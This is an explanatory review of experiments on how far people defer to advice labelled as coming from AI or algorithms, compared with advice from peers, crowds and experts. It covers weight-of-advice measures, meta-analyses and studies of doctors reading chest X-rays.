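# Do people defer to AI more than to other confident advisors?

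## What deference is and how experiments measure it

Deference means changing one's answer to match an advisor's recommendation or move closer to it. The advisor can be a person, a crowd, an algorithm, a chatbot or a test result. Psychologists have studied deference to human advisors since at least the 1990s, and since about 2020 many experiments have used an artificial intelligence (AI) system as the advisor. These experiments often show that people accept wrong recommendations, which researchers commonly describe as overtrust in AI or over-reliance on it.

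People accept wrong recommendations from colleagues, doctors and instruments as well as from AI. If someone follows a chatbot's wrong answer but would have followed the same answer from a confident colleague, the episode is evidence of how people use advice in general, not of too much trust in AI in particular.

Overtrust is deference beyond what the advisor's accuracy warrants. It is specific to AI only if people overtrust an AI more than a matched human, meaning one whom the experimenter describes as equally accurate and expert and who gives the advice in the same way. To show this, an experiment needs a measure of deference and a benchmark for how much deference is warranted, given what is known about the accuracy of both the advisor and the person being advised.

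### The advice-taking experiment

The usual measures of deference come from a procedure called the judge-advisor system. A participant, the judge, answers a question alone, sees an advisor's answer, and then answers again. Any change between the two answers is a sign that the advice influenced the judge. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how AI researchers adopted this procedure, at first mostly with systems that pick one label from a fixed set.

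In a typical experiment with human advisors, Yaniv (2004, *Receiving Other People's Advice*) asked 30 undergraduates for the dates of 15 historical events. In the sample item, a participant first answers that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, and the screen then shows that "advisor K" said 1830. For each question, a computer drew the advice at random from 50 estimates that other students had given earlier. Yaniv did not tell participants who was right, and paid them a small bonus for each final estimate with a smaller than average error.

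The standard measure for numerical answers is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a person first says 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 112, they have moved 12 of the 40 points toward the advice, a weight of 0.30. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it outright. In the Suez question, a judge who moved from 1905 to 1885 would have covered 20 of the 75 years between their first estimate and the advice, a weight of 0.27.

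The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it gives odd values when someone moves away from the advice or beyond it. This is a minor problem in practice, since more than 95 percent of the final estimates in Yaniv's experiment lay between the judge's first answer and the advice. Averaging is a bigger problem, because a mean weight of 0.30 could come from a group in which everyone moves 30 percent of the way to the advice, or from one in which three people in ten adopt it fully and the rest ignore it. Real groups are a mixture. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) reports that judges in earlier experiments chose either their own estimate or the advice in close to half of all cases and took the plain average in about a fifth. Two advisors could therefore have the same mean weight even if far more people fully adopted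 one advisor's answers, which is the behaviour that worries most critics of AI advice.

### How far people move towards human advice

Participants in Yaniv's experiment gave the advice a mean weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 had an average below 0.5. They favoured their own answers even though the advisors were slightly more accurate, with an average error of about 50 years compared with the participants' 56. Psychologists call this tendency egocentric discounting. Bonaccio and Dalal (2006) reviewed the early research that found it in *Advice taking and decision-making*, and later work has supported it. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) covered 143 studies from 2006 to 2020 and concluded that in estimation tasks people move on average about a third of the way towards the advisor's answer.

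Whether a third is too little depends on the benchmark. Bednarik and Schultze derive one for the simplest case, in which both estimates are independent and neither person errs systematically in one direction. Take each person's error variance, the average squared distance between their estimates and the truth. The best weight is then:

weight on the advice = judge's error variance / (judge's error variance + advisor's error variance)

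The best weight on the advice is 0.5 when the judge and advisor are equally accurate, and 0.75 when the judge's error variance is three times the advisor's. Averaging works well when the two are equally accurate because their errors can offset each other. In the Suez question, one estimate was too late and the other too early, so their midpoint, 1867.5, is close to 1869, the year the canal opened.

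By this standard the students in Yaniv's experiment used too little advice. Yaniv calculated from the correct answers that the best average weight would have been 0.44, which was 0.17 higher than the students' actual average. Still, seeing one stranger's guess cut the average error from 56 years to 45, and adding 0.17 to every weight would have improved the final estimates by only another 3 to 6 percent, too little to distinguish from chance. The formula also shows that a judge can give advice too little weight and still get most of the benefit. A judge who is exactly as accurate as the advisor, but believes the advisor's error variance is three times as large, will put a weight of 0.25 on the advice. That reduces the judge's error variance by 37.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for a plain average.

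The figure of one third also depends on how much people know. The better-informed half of Yaniv's participants gave the advice a weight of 0.20, and the other half gave it 0.33. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies that show the same pattern with AI advisors, in which experts tend to reject even superior recommendations while novices accept poor ones. A study of novices using AI and a study of experts hearing colleagues would therefore get different results even if the type of advisor had no effect. The number of advisors seems to matter less than it should. Yaniv (2012) reports that people give other opinions about the same total weight whether they see two, four or eight of them.

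The form of the task matters at least as much. Kämmer and colleagues found much weaker evidence of discounting when people choose between options than when they estimate quantities. In one study, participants predicting whether a stock's price would rise or fall relied on their advisors more than the advisors' track records justified. In two other studies, people used advice that was transparently poor. These people overtrusted human advisors, or came close to it. Many AI experiments use choices between options, so a high rate of agreement with an AI in such a task does not contradict the one-third figure, which comes from a different kind of task.

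Answering a question before getting advice seems to reduce deference in the laboratory. In studies covered by the same review, people who had not yet made an estimate ended up closer to the advisor's answer than people who had. Someone who takes a question straight to a chatbot or a colleague skips that step.

### Why people discount advice

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own estimate but can only guess at the advisor's, so their own answer seems better supported. This fits the finding that people who know more discount advice more, since they have more reasons to recall. Yaniv rejects the explanation that people simply flatter themselves, because it would not easily explain why those who knew less took more advice. Yaniv also thinks commitment to an earlier answer explains little, because participants typed their answers in private, never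 had to justify them and earned money for accuracy.

Later evidence has made this explanation look incomplete. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining other people's estimates, even though they had the same feedback about past accuracy in both cases. The experiment then tested two explanations for the extra weight people gave themselves, unequal access to reasons and inflated belief in their own ability, and neither was adequate. Another possible explanation is anchoring, the habit of adjusting too little from a starting number. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists it alongside unequal access to reasons and notes that both can operate at once.

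*Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* instead considers how discounting advice might be useful. Other people have their own interests, and what they say is less reliable than what one sees for oneself. A person who resists messages that conflict with their prior beliefs gains some protection against being misled but loses some good advice. On this view, trust in the advisor or a good argument can overcome the resistance.

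These accounts imply different things about AI, but research on human advisors alone cannot show which is right. Anchoring should work the same way whoever gives the advice. If people discount advice because they can't see the reasons for it, a chatbot that writes out a page of reasons should carry more weight than a colleague who offers only a number, but no more than a colleague who writes the same page. The word "AI" itself might change behaviour only if people are vigilant about an advisor's interests, and it could do so in either direction. Some users may think software has nothing to gain from misleading them, while others may suspect the company that sells it.

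### Right and wrong advice in choices between options

When people choose between fixed options, researchers measure how often they follow wrong advice, because a choice can't move partway toward a recommendation. They can compare this follow rate with the rate for correct advice. The difference between the two, called discrimination, shows whether people can tell good recommendations from bad ones.

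The follow rate can rise without any improvement in discrimination. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants saw advice in plainer or richer forms from an AI that was right on 75 percent of trials. The richer forms had almost exactly the effect of making participants agree with the AI more often across the board, and did not make them better at spotting its errors. Since the AI was usually right, the extra agreement still produced more correct decisions. When participants overruled the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one.

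A simple example shows what such counts can and cannot establish. A question has two options. The person answering is right 60 percent of the time, the advisor is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. There are four possible situations.

| Person's first answer | Advisor's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32 |
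| Right | Wrong | 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08 |

A researcher who looks only at final answers can mistake agreement for deference. For example, a participant might answer 100 questions without ever reading the advice, which is wrong on 20 of them. If the participant makes the same mistake as the advisor on 8 of those 20, the researcher will find that they "followed" wrong advice 40 percent of the time. If they also answer 48 of the other 80 correctly, they will seem to discriminate between good and bad advice, because they "followed" correct advice 60 percent of the time.

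*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people rely on AI appropriately. Ten of them used what the review calls the traditional view, which counts any wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had given that answer before seeing the advice. Experiments can avoid this problem by recording the first answer and looking at what people do when they and the advisor disagree. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) does this for language models, the systems behind chatbots. It calculates how often people switch to the model's answer when the model is right and they were wrong, and how often they keep their own when the model is wrong.

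The same study shows a smaller ambiguity in the word "wrong". Every incorrect option on a multiple-choice question from a law school admission test is equally incorrect, but a wrong recommendation in a numerical task can still be closer to the truth than the person's own guess, so moving towards it improves the person's answer.

### Why following wrong advice is not by itself overtrust

Suppose the person in the table learns that the advisor disagrees. Only the two middle rows remain possible, and their probabilities add up to 0.44. The row in which the advisor is right has a probability of 0.32, so the advisor now has a 0.32/0.44, or about 73 percent, chance of being right. With no other information, the person should switch to the advisor's answer.

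A person who always switches to the advisor's answer is right on 80 percent of the questions, against 60 percent without the advisor. In many studies, though, this would look like severe over-reliance, because the person follows wrong advice 100 percent of the time and shows zero discrimination. Trying to be more careful by switching less often can lower accuracy. Someone who followed the advisor in a random 73 percent of disagreements would adopt fewer wrong recommendations but would be right only about 75 percent of the time overall.

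The result does not depend much on the assumption that errors are independent. If the person and the advisor never made the same mistake, the advisor would be right in 67 percent of disagreements. If the advisor erred only on questions the person also got wrong, it would be right in 100 percent. On a two-option question, the more accurate party is always more likely to be right when the two disagree, unless something about the particular question suggests otherwise.

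People often have some way of telling when the advisor is likely to be wrong. Suppose the advisor is right 80 percent of the time and the person is usually right 60 percent of the time, but has good grounds for being 90 percent sure of this answer. The advisor's chance of being right in a disagreement then falls to 0.08/0.26, or 31 percent, and the person should keep their own answer. Someone who could recognise every advisor mistake that they had avoided themselves would be right on 92 percent of the questions, 12 points more than someone who always follows the advisor. A low score on discrimination may therefore mean a missed opportunity, but it amounts to overtrust only if the person had some way to tell the advisor's mistakes from its correct answers.

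*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes two ways to judge whether reliance on an AI is appropriate. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepts the AI's recommendation when it is correct and rejects it otherwise. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person defers when the AI can be expected to do better than they would. The paper argues against grading by outcome because the grade then depends on something that only becomes clear afterwards. This argument is strong, since few people would call a patient gullible for following a good doctor's mistaken diagnosis.

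Judging a person's strategy for using advice requires an estimate of the advisor's accuracy. This can be either the advisor's actual accuracy or the accuracy the person could have inferred from the evidence available at the time. The two often agree, but they can differ in experiments because researchers who want to study errors tend to include many of them in the advice.

An experimenter might tell participants that a diagnostic aid is right 80 percent of the time, then show them a set of cases in which it is right only half the time. A participant who is right 60 percent of the time alone and follows the aid in every disagreement will do worse than by ignoring it. This participant overtrusts the aid relative to its actual accuracy, but not relative to the evidence the participant had, at least until the errors become visible. The reverse can also happen. A person might see an advisor fail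 in most of the practice rounds and keep following it, and the advisor might then prove excellent over the long run. This person defers more than the evidence supported, even though the advisor's actual accuracy would have justified it.

Both senses are useful. A hospital deciding whether to install a system needs to know how accurate it actually is, because misplaced deference harms patients whether or not the staff could have known better. A claim that people are credulous towards AI is about their judgment, so it should be assessed against the evidence they had.

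That evidence includes what people know about the question itself. In one of Yaniv's experiments, the computer made up advice by shifting each participant's first estimate up or down by a fixed number of years, so that half of the advice pointed towards the truth and half away from it. Participants never learned which was which, but overall they gave more weight to the helpful advice, presumably because more of what they remembered agreed with it. Among the better-informed half, the most distant advice received a weight of 0.27 when it was helpful and 0.18 when it was misleading. So even without a track record to go on, people can have some grounds for resisting a bad recommendation, though they act on those grounds imperfectly.

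People may also follow advice for reasons other than accuracy, such as keeping the peace with a colleague. Kämmer and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks may be the wrong measure for people who care about their relationship with the advisor, and they cite experiments in which advisors penalised those who disregarded their advice. Most laboratory studies use anonymous advisors, which removes this pressure, so they may underestimate how far people defer to colleagues they will see again.

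### Label effects and message effects

A chatbot's answer usually differs from a colleague's in more than its source, and may be longer, more fluent and more exact. If people defer to the chatbot more, the cause could be a label effect or a message effect. A label effect is a difference in deference caused only by what people are told about the source, while a message effect is caused by the content, length, fluency or tone of the advice. Experimenters isolate the label effect by giving everyone the same advice and changing only the name attached to it. To isolate the message effect, they keep the name fixed and change the wording.

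Message effects occur even when no AI is involved. In one experiment that Kämmer and colleagues describe, people gave more weight to advice on the length of the river Po when the figure was a precise 366 kilometres than when it was a round 400. People also tend to defer more to confident advisors. If chatbots habitually give exact figures in an assured tone, people may follow them for the same reasons they would follow a colleague who wrote that way, not because they are machines. Telling users that the source is an AI might reduce a label effect, but reducing a message effect would require changing how the system writes.

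*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* independently varied the source and the political slant of advice on a morally sensitive health question. The source had a detectable but small effect on whether people would take the advice, accounting for about 1 percent of the variation.

Participants who give more weight to advice because it is labelled as coming from an AI are not necessarily overtrusting it. If they have good reason to think that an AI is more accurate than a randomly chosen student, they should give its advice more weight, just as they should with a doctor. Experiments therefore need to compare the AI with a human advisor who gives the same message and whom participants believe to be equally accurate. A difference in expected accuracy then can't explain greater deference to the AI.

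Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is better than the human alternative. Algorithm appreciation, a term from Logg and colleagues, is the opposite tendency to give advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from people. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking the evidence oneself, and a study can report it without testing a human advisor.

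## The same estimate attributed to an algorithm or to people

The average of many people's guesses is both a human judgment and the output of a simple algorithm, so Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, could measure the effect of the label without deceiving anyone. They gave every participant the same number, and told some that it came from people and others that it came from an algorithm.

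In their first experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds and guessed again. The advice was the average guess of 415 people in an earlier study, and the person weighed 164 pounds. Participants who read that an algorithm had calculated the figure from earlier estimates moved an average of 45% of the way toward it, compared with 30% for participants who read that it was the average of those estimates. The algorithm group's confidence also rose more between the first and second guesses.

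The researchers then asked participants questions that seem less suited to calculation, such as where songs would place on the Billboard Hot 100 chart or how much one stranger would enjoy a date with another. The label made a similar difference each time.

| Task | Human source | Weight with human label | Weight with algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight from a photograph | Average of earlier participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
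| Chart position of songs | 275 earlier participants | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 48 earlier participants | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Body weight, second experiment | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Specialists did not expect this result. Logg and colleagues asked 119 academics, recruited mainly through the mailing list of a society for research on judgment, to predict the outcome of the dating experiment. On average, the academics thought people would give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's. *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, a 2026 conference presentation by Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, reported two further studies with identical advice under different labels. The researchers were trying to reproduce algorithm aversion and showed participants feedback that the algorithm was good but imperfect. Participants still discounted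 the algorithm's advice less than the human advice.

In the first experiment, the algorithm label brought people closer to the right amount of deference. The formula for the best weight implies that someone who receives the average of hundreds of independent guesses should move almost all the way to it, because most of the individual errors cancel out. Both groups moved less than halfway, so the extra deference to the algorithm was not overtrust.

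In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, 671 participants received advice either from one person, drawn at random from a pool of 314, or from an algorithm based on the estimates of all 314. They gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. The best weight is 0.5 for a single equally accurate stranger and close to 1 for the pooled estimate. Participants therefore deferred more to the algorithm but also undertrusted it more, falling short of the best weight by about 0.66, compared with 0.26 for the person.

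### Choosing against one's own judgment

Many of the studies behind the idea of algorithm aversion asked people to choose between an algorithm's answer and their own. Since people discount human advice too, those who chose their own answer could have distrusted algorithms or just preferred their own opinion. Logg and colleagues separated these explanations with a task from that earlier research, ranking a US state by its number of departing airline passengers. Before seeing any information about the state, 403 participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus.

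Participants chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's 88 percent of the time, and over their own 66 percent of the time. Their confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both conditions, but they had more confidence in themselves than in a fellow participant. If the study had included only the second condition, readers could easily have concluded that a third of people turned the algorithm down because it was an algorithm, when they largely preferred their own judgment.

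However, the 88 percent doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because the instructions described the algorithm as a sophisticated model developed by experienced transportation analysts and said nothing comparable about the other participant. Most people would prefer an analyst's estimate to a random stranger's even if no algorithm were involved.

The algorithm's advantage also depended on who received the advice. In the last main experiment, 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public estimated the weight in the photograph and made three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. The public gave more weight to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals heavily discounted advice from either source, moving their estimates toward it by less than the usual 30 percent or so. The two groups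 forecast about equally well with human advice, but the public did better with the algorithm's advice because the professionals used it so little. Three forecasts are too few to judge accuracy reliably, and the advice on one of them was poor, giving a 12 percent chance of sanctions over a cyber attack that did lead to sanctions.

### Harder questions and wrong advice

The advice in most of these experiments was good, so they provide little evidence about what happens when an algorithm is wrong. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) tested this directly in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*. Across three experiments, they showed a total of 1,500 participants photographs of crowds and asked how many people were in each. They attributed the advice either to "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or to the average guess of 5,000 other people.

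In the first experiment, the advice was always the true number. The algorithm label raised the weight of advice by about 0.11 on easy photographs and by a further 0.04 on hard ones. In the second experiment, each participant received advice under both labels, and the algorithm label had a clear advantage only on hard photographs. The difference on easy photographs was too small to distinguish from chance. The label's additional effect on hard photographs was almost the same size in all three experiments, although the researchers note that earlier studies had found either no effect of difficulty or the opposite effect.

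In the third experiment, Bogert and colleagues made half of the advice wrong by doubling the true number. Participants gave wrong advice about 0.11 less weight than correct advice when it came from the crowd, and a little over 0.14 less when it came from the algorithm. The researchers conclude that people penalise an algorithm more for bad advice, but the statistical evidence for a difference between the two penalties is weak.

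The algorithm received a larger penalty for bad advice than the crowd did, but it started from a higher weight, so people did not necessarily follow its bad advice less often. If the coefficients are read as simple on-off comparisons, the algorithm label added roughly 0.09 to the weight of correct advice on easy photographs and 0.06 to the weight of wrong advice. On that reading, participants told good advice from bad slightly better when they thought it came from an algorithm, but they still moved further towards the algorithm's mistakes than towards the crowd's.

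*Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task* (Bogert, Lauharatanahirun and Schecter, 2022) describes a later experiment in which the algorithm label seems to have made people's answers less accurate. Each of the 154 participants was given 18 puzzles in which they had to find a word that connects several others. Half of the advice was wrong. Some participants believed that it came from an algorithm trained on similar problems, and the rest believed that it was the consensus of other people. The algorithm group changed 31 percent of their answers and the crowd group 18 percent. The algorithm group also reported more confidence in their final answers, but only 66.5 percent of those answers were right, compared with 79.7 percent in the crowd group.

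The counts in the paper let us work out how each group did before it saw any advice, and they suggest that something other than the algorithm label led people into error.

| | Algorithm label | Crowd label |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 59% | 73% |
| Final answers that were right | 67% | 80% |
| Wrong first answers that people changed | 68% | 60% |
| Right first answers that people changed | 6% | 3% |

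Before receiving advice, the algorithm group answered correctly 14 percentage points less often than the crowd group. Advice then improved both groups by similar amounts, about 8 points for the algorithm group and 7 for the crowd group. The algorithm group changed more of its answers largely because more of them were wrong to begin with, and people mostly change wrong answers. If the crowd group had started with as large a share of wrong answers as the algorithm group, and had otherwise behaved as it did, it would have changed about 26 percent of its answers instead of 18.

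The label probably still had some effect on revision, because Bogert and colleagues found more revision in the algorithm group even after controlling for whether the first answer was right. Among people who changed a wrong first answer, 40 percent of the algorithm group reached the right answer, compared with 55 percent of the other group. But a group that is worse at the puzzles may also be worse at recognising a good suggestion. The two groups may have differed in ability by chance, or people who expected an algorithm's help may have put less effort into their first answers. In the crowd-counting research, participants who received the algorithm's advice spent slightly less time on later questions, which weakly supports the second explanation.

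### Two sources with the same stated accuracy

Most of the experiments so far did not tell participants how accurate each source was, so people who gave the algorithm more weight may have done so because they expected it to be better. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) tried to equalize these expectations by telling participants that the advisor, whether human or AI, was 80 percent accurate.

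Participants did four tasks: dating a painting to an artistic period, recognising a US city from a photograph, judging whether an online comment was sarcastic, and guessing whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. They placed a slider between two possible answers to show how sure they were, saw the advisor's position on it, and could then move their own. The advice was generated the same way under both labels, by averaging the responses of about 50 earlier participants and adding random shifts. Its accuracy was between 73 and 81 percent.

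The researchers divided advice-taking into two stages. They first recorded whether a participant responded at all, defined as moving the slider by at least 3.5 percent of its width, and then how far those who responded moved it. A mean weight of advice does not separate these two measures.

The label affected whether participants responded to the advice, but had no detectable effect on how far they moved once they had decided to respond. They responded to AI advice on 52 percent of the art questions and to human advice on 46 percent. The gap was about the same for cities and incomes. For sarcasm, they responded more often to human advice (40 percent) than to AI advice (34 percent).

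The direction of the gap matched people's beliefs about which advisor would do the task better. On average, participants thought that an AI would be better than an ordinary person at recognising art and cities and at guessing incomes, but worse at detecting sarcasm. Participants who thought their type of advisor was better suited to the task were also more likely to respond to its advice. These results fit poorly with a general inclination to obey machines, because that inclination should have appeared in the sarcasm task too.

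A gap of about 6 points remained in every task even though the two sources were described as equally accurate. Participants may not have fully believed the stated accuracy, or may have thought that the AI would be right on different questions from a person. Beliefs about the task are also an incomplete explanation. When Vodrahalli and colleagues repeated the art task with a stated accuracy of 65 percent, the link between belief and response disappeared, and at 95 percent the estimated link was reversed.

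They also ran a version with 37 dermatologists, who judged from photographs whether a skin lesion needed a biopsy. The advice came from a real image-recognition model and was right in 83 percent of cases. The doctors responded to it 29.7 percent of the time when it was labeled as AI and 29.8 percent when it was labeled as human, and their accuracy improved by about 6 points with either label. With so few doctors, the study could have missed a modest label effect. The researchers also point out that in practice a second opinion usually comes from a colleague the doctor knows and trusts.

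### A peer is a weak comparison

In nearly all of these experiments, the human advisor was a crowd of ordinary people or a single fellow participant. This is a fair comparison for testing whether people prefer algorithms to their peers, but a poor one for testing whether they are unusually deferential to AI, because people also defer more to some humans than to others.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (2023), by Bailey and colleagues, covers 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32 percent of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37 percent when it was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested high quality. The 16-point difference between the lowest and highest figures is about the same as the effect of the word "algorithm" in the experiments by Logg and colleagues. People may therefore treat an algorithm's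 advice as they would a well-qualified person's, and the peer comparison cannot rule this out.

In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) included both kinds of human advisor, fellow students and academic linguists. They asked students to read 30 Japanese news articles and estimate what percentage of each text a human had written. GPT-2, an older language model, had produced some or all of the text in 20 of them. In the first sessions, the students then saw an estimate from either ChatGPT, using GPT-4, or another student. In 2025 the researchers added sessions with estimates from academic linguists, from ChatGPT again, and from students in the earlier sessions.

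Unlike most of the experiments above, this one used each source's own estimates. These differed in quality, so the results combine the effect of the label with the effect of the numbers. The linguists, unlike the students, were also not paid for accuracy.

| Advisor | Sessions | Average error of the advice, in percentage points | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2023–24 | 27.9 | 0.59 |
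| Student in the same session | 2023–24 | 28.1 | 0.33 |
| ChatGPT | 2025 | 27.8 | 0.51 |
| Student from an earlier session | 2025 | 28.4 | 0.32 |
| Linguist | 2025 | 30.8 | 0.55 |

How ChatGPT compared with human advisors depended on who the humans were. Participants gave ChatGPT between one and a half times and nearly twice the weight they gave students. They gave linguists slightly less weight than ChatGPT had received in 2023–24, and slightly more than it received in 2025. Fu and Hanaki suggest that beliefs about AI detection had shifted between the two periods. The 2025 comparison is the better one because the linguist and ChatGPT sessions took place in the same year and followed the same procedure.

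The table also shows a case of overtrust in people. Participants gave the linguists' estimates far more weight than the students', even though the linguists' estimates were the least accurate of all. This was reasonable given what participants could have known, since a professor of linguistics sounds like a good judge of whether a human wrote a text.

The students' own first estimates were off by about 29 points, about as much as the advice they received. If the errors were independent, the best weight to give any of these advisors would have been near 0.5. By this rough benchmark, students gave about the right weight to ChatGPT in 2025, a little too much in the earlier sessions, and too little to each other throughout. If ChatGPT had been compared only with peers, undertrust in peers could have looked like overtrust in AI.

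Other experiments with different human advisors also give mixed results. Fu and Hanaki cite a 2025 study of numerical estimates in which people did not consistently rely on AI more than on peers. They also cite a 2022 study of medical and financial decisions in which people moved further towards advice from human experts than towards advice from AI.

### Averages across many studies

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Qin and colleagues in *Psychological Bulletin*, is the largest recent attempt to pool this research. It combines 442 comparisons of AI with humans from 163 studies, with 82,078 participants. It reports each difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, with positive values indicating a preference for AI. On this scale, the label effects in the photograph and dating experiments by Logg and colleagues were a little over 0.4.

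Qin and colleagues report two averages because they think the answer depends on two beliefs. Where people regard AI as more capable than humans and see no need for a response tailored to the individual, they prefer AI by 0.27. Otherwise, they prefer humans by 0.50. The sarcasm result fits this account, since those participants thought people were more capable. Results vary widely even where people hold both beliefs. With eight outliers removed, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* estimates that a new study's result in these contexts would fall between −0.14 and 0.67 about 80 percent of the time.

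The researchers also tested whether preferences depended on the AI's form (a physical robot or an intangible algorithm) and on whether each participant saw one source or both. Other moderators they tested included the type of outcome, the kind of sample, and national conditions such as unemployment and internet use.

Two other pooled analyses lean towards a preference for humans. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effects from 76,142 participants across two decades of consumer research and found an average effect of −0.21. The size of the aversion varied with the domain and with what researchers called the AI, and they argue that it often results from how researchers study the question. *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, a research summary from the American Marketing Association, describes a meta-analysis that separates people who must decide whether to accept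 a recommendation from those who only evaluate it. The first group preferred human advice, while the second showed no significant preference. The preference for humans was weaker when the decision had little personal relevance. Guessing a stranger's weight has very little, which may help to explain why experiments of that kind so often favour the algorithm.

These averages cover much more than deference to advice. The studies pooled by Qin and colleagues include work on automated job interviews, restaurant service and self-driving cars, and many measured attitudes, such as trust or perceived fairness, instead of behaviour. The analysis separates behaviour from attitudes, but none of its moderators records whether the AI and the human gave the same message, so the number of pooled studies that measured behaviour with the message held fixed is unknown. At least two of the more than 80 articles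 on the list did so, one by Logg and colleagues and one by Vodrahalli and colleagues. Neither of the papers by Bogert and colleagues is on the list. A preference for humans in the pooled results is therefore compatible with people deferring more to an algorithm than to a crowd that gives the same estimate.

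## Wrong advice to professionals, labelled as an AI's or an expert's

Most of the experiments with identical advice asked members of the public about matters outside their work and labelled the advice as an algorithm's or their peers'. Professionals have training of their own and usually turn to a specialist when they want a person's advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave doctors advice, some of it wrong, labelled as an AI's or an expert's.

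### Chest X-rays with right and wrong advice

The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, all from the United States or Canada. The second group often looks at chest X-rays but has less training in reading them than radiologists do. Each participant read eight X-rays online, each with a short patient history, a list of findings and a proposed diagnosis.

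Human experts prepared all the advice. Some participants read that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and the others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both groups read that their source had performed "on par with experts in the field", so Dr. Johnson is nearly a matched human comparison for the AI.

Every doctor received correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two, chosen at random. The wrong diagnoses came with plausible supporting findings. Doctors could accept the proposed diagnosis, modify it slightly, or reject it and suggest another.

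Gaube and colleagues report that radiologists were 40 percent more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors 38 percent more accurate. The groups differed greatly despite these similar figures. The researchers counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as a correct answer, whatever the doctor suggested instead, so accuracy on those cases is the share of wrong advice that doctors rejected. The gap in accuracy between correct and wrong advice therefore grows when doctors agree more often with either kind.

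The paper also gives the share of doctors who followed both pieces of wrong advice and the share who followed neither. The rest must have followed exactly one, so the follow rates can be calculated from these shares. The rates for correct advice below are based on reading the reported accuracy gaps as percentage points.

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Followed both pieces of wrong advice | 28% | 42% |
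| Followed neither | 28% | 17% |
| Follow rate on wrong advice | 50% | 62% |
| Follow rate on correct advice | about 90% | about 75% |
| Discrimination | about 41 points | about 13 points |

The less specialised doctors accepted more of the wrong advice and less of the correct advice than the radiologists did, so their difficulty was in telling good advice from bad, not in deferring too much overall. A doctor who accepted every diagnosis would have been right on 75 percent of the cases. By these figures, the radiologists averaged about 80 percent and the other doctors about 66 percent, so the other doctors would have scored higher by accepting everything.

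None of the doctors read the X-rays without advice, so some who "followed" a wrong diagnosis might have reached it alone. This is likely because several cases tested known weaknesses in reading chest X-rays. Doctors often miss abnormalities behind the heart and at the tops of the lungs, and accuracy was much lower with wrong advice in the two cases that required checking those areas.

The label made no detectable difference to diagnostic accuracy in either group. Doctors went wrong at similar rates whether they thought the mistake was CHEST-AI's or Dr. Johnson's, which counts against AI-specific overtrust. However, if the coefficients for the source describe the cases with wrong advice, their margins of error are wide enough to include a gap of more than 15 percentage points between the labels in both groups. Finding no difference is also weaker evidence than a test designed to show that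 the two rates are equivalent.

### What doctors thought of the advice and what they did with it

The radiologists did prefer advice they thought came from Dr. Johnson, rating it about half a point higher on a seven-point scale than advice they thought came from an AI. The ratings covered whether they agreed with the findings, found them useful, trusted the source and would consult it again. The other doctors' ratings differed by 0.22 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

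Radiologists rated advice lower when it was labelled as an AI's, but their diagnoses showed no sign of this aversion. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect a diagnosis, or that the ratings may not have reflected what doctors thought. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found that members of the public also rated identical medical advice as less reliable and less empathic when they believed AI was involved, but such ratings don't measure deference.

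In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), much of the same team repeated the experiment two years later with only correct advice. They gave 223 doctors the same X-rays and the same two source descriptions, and added arrows to some images to mark the relevant area. Because all the advice was correct, doctors could only be wrong by rejecting it, so accuracy again measured agreement with the advice.

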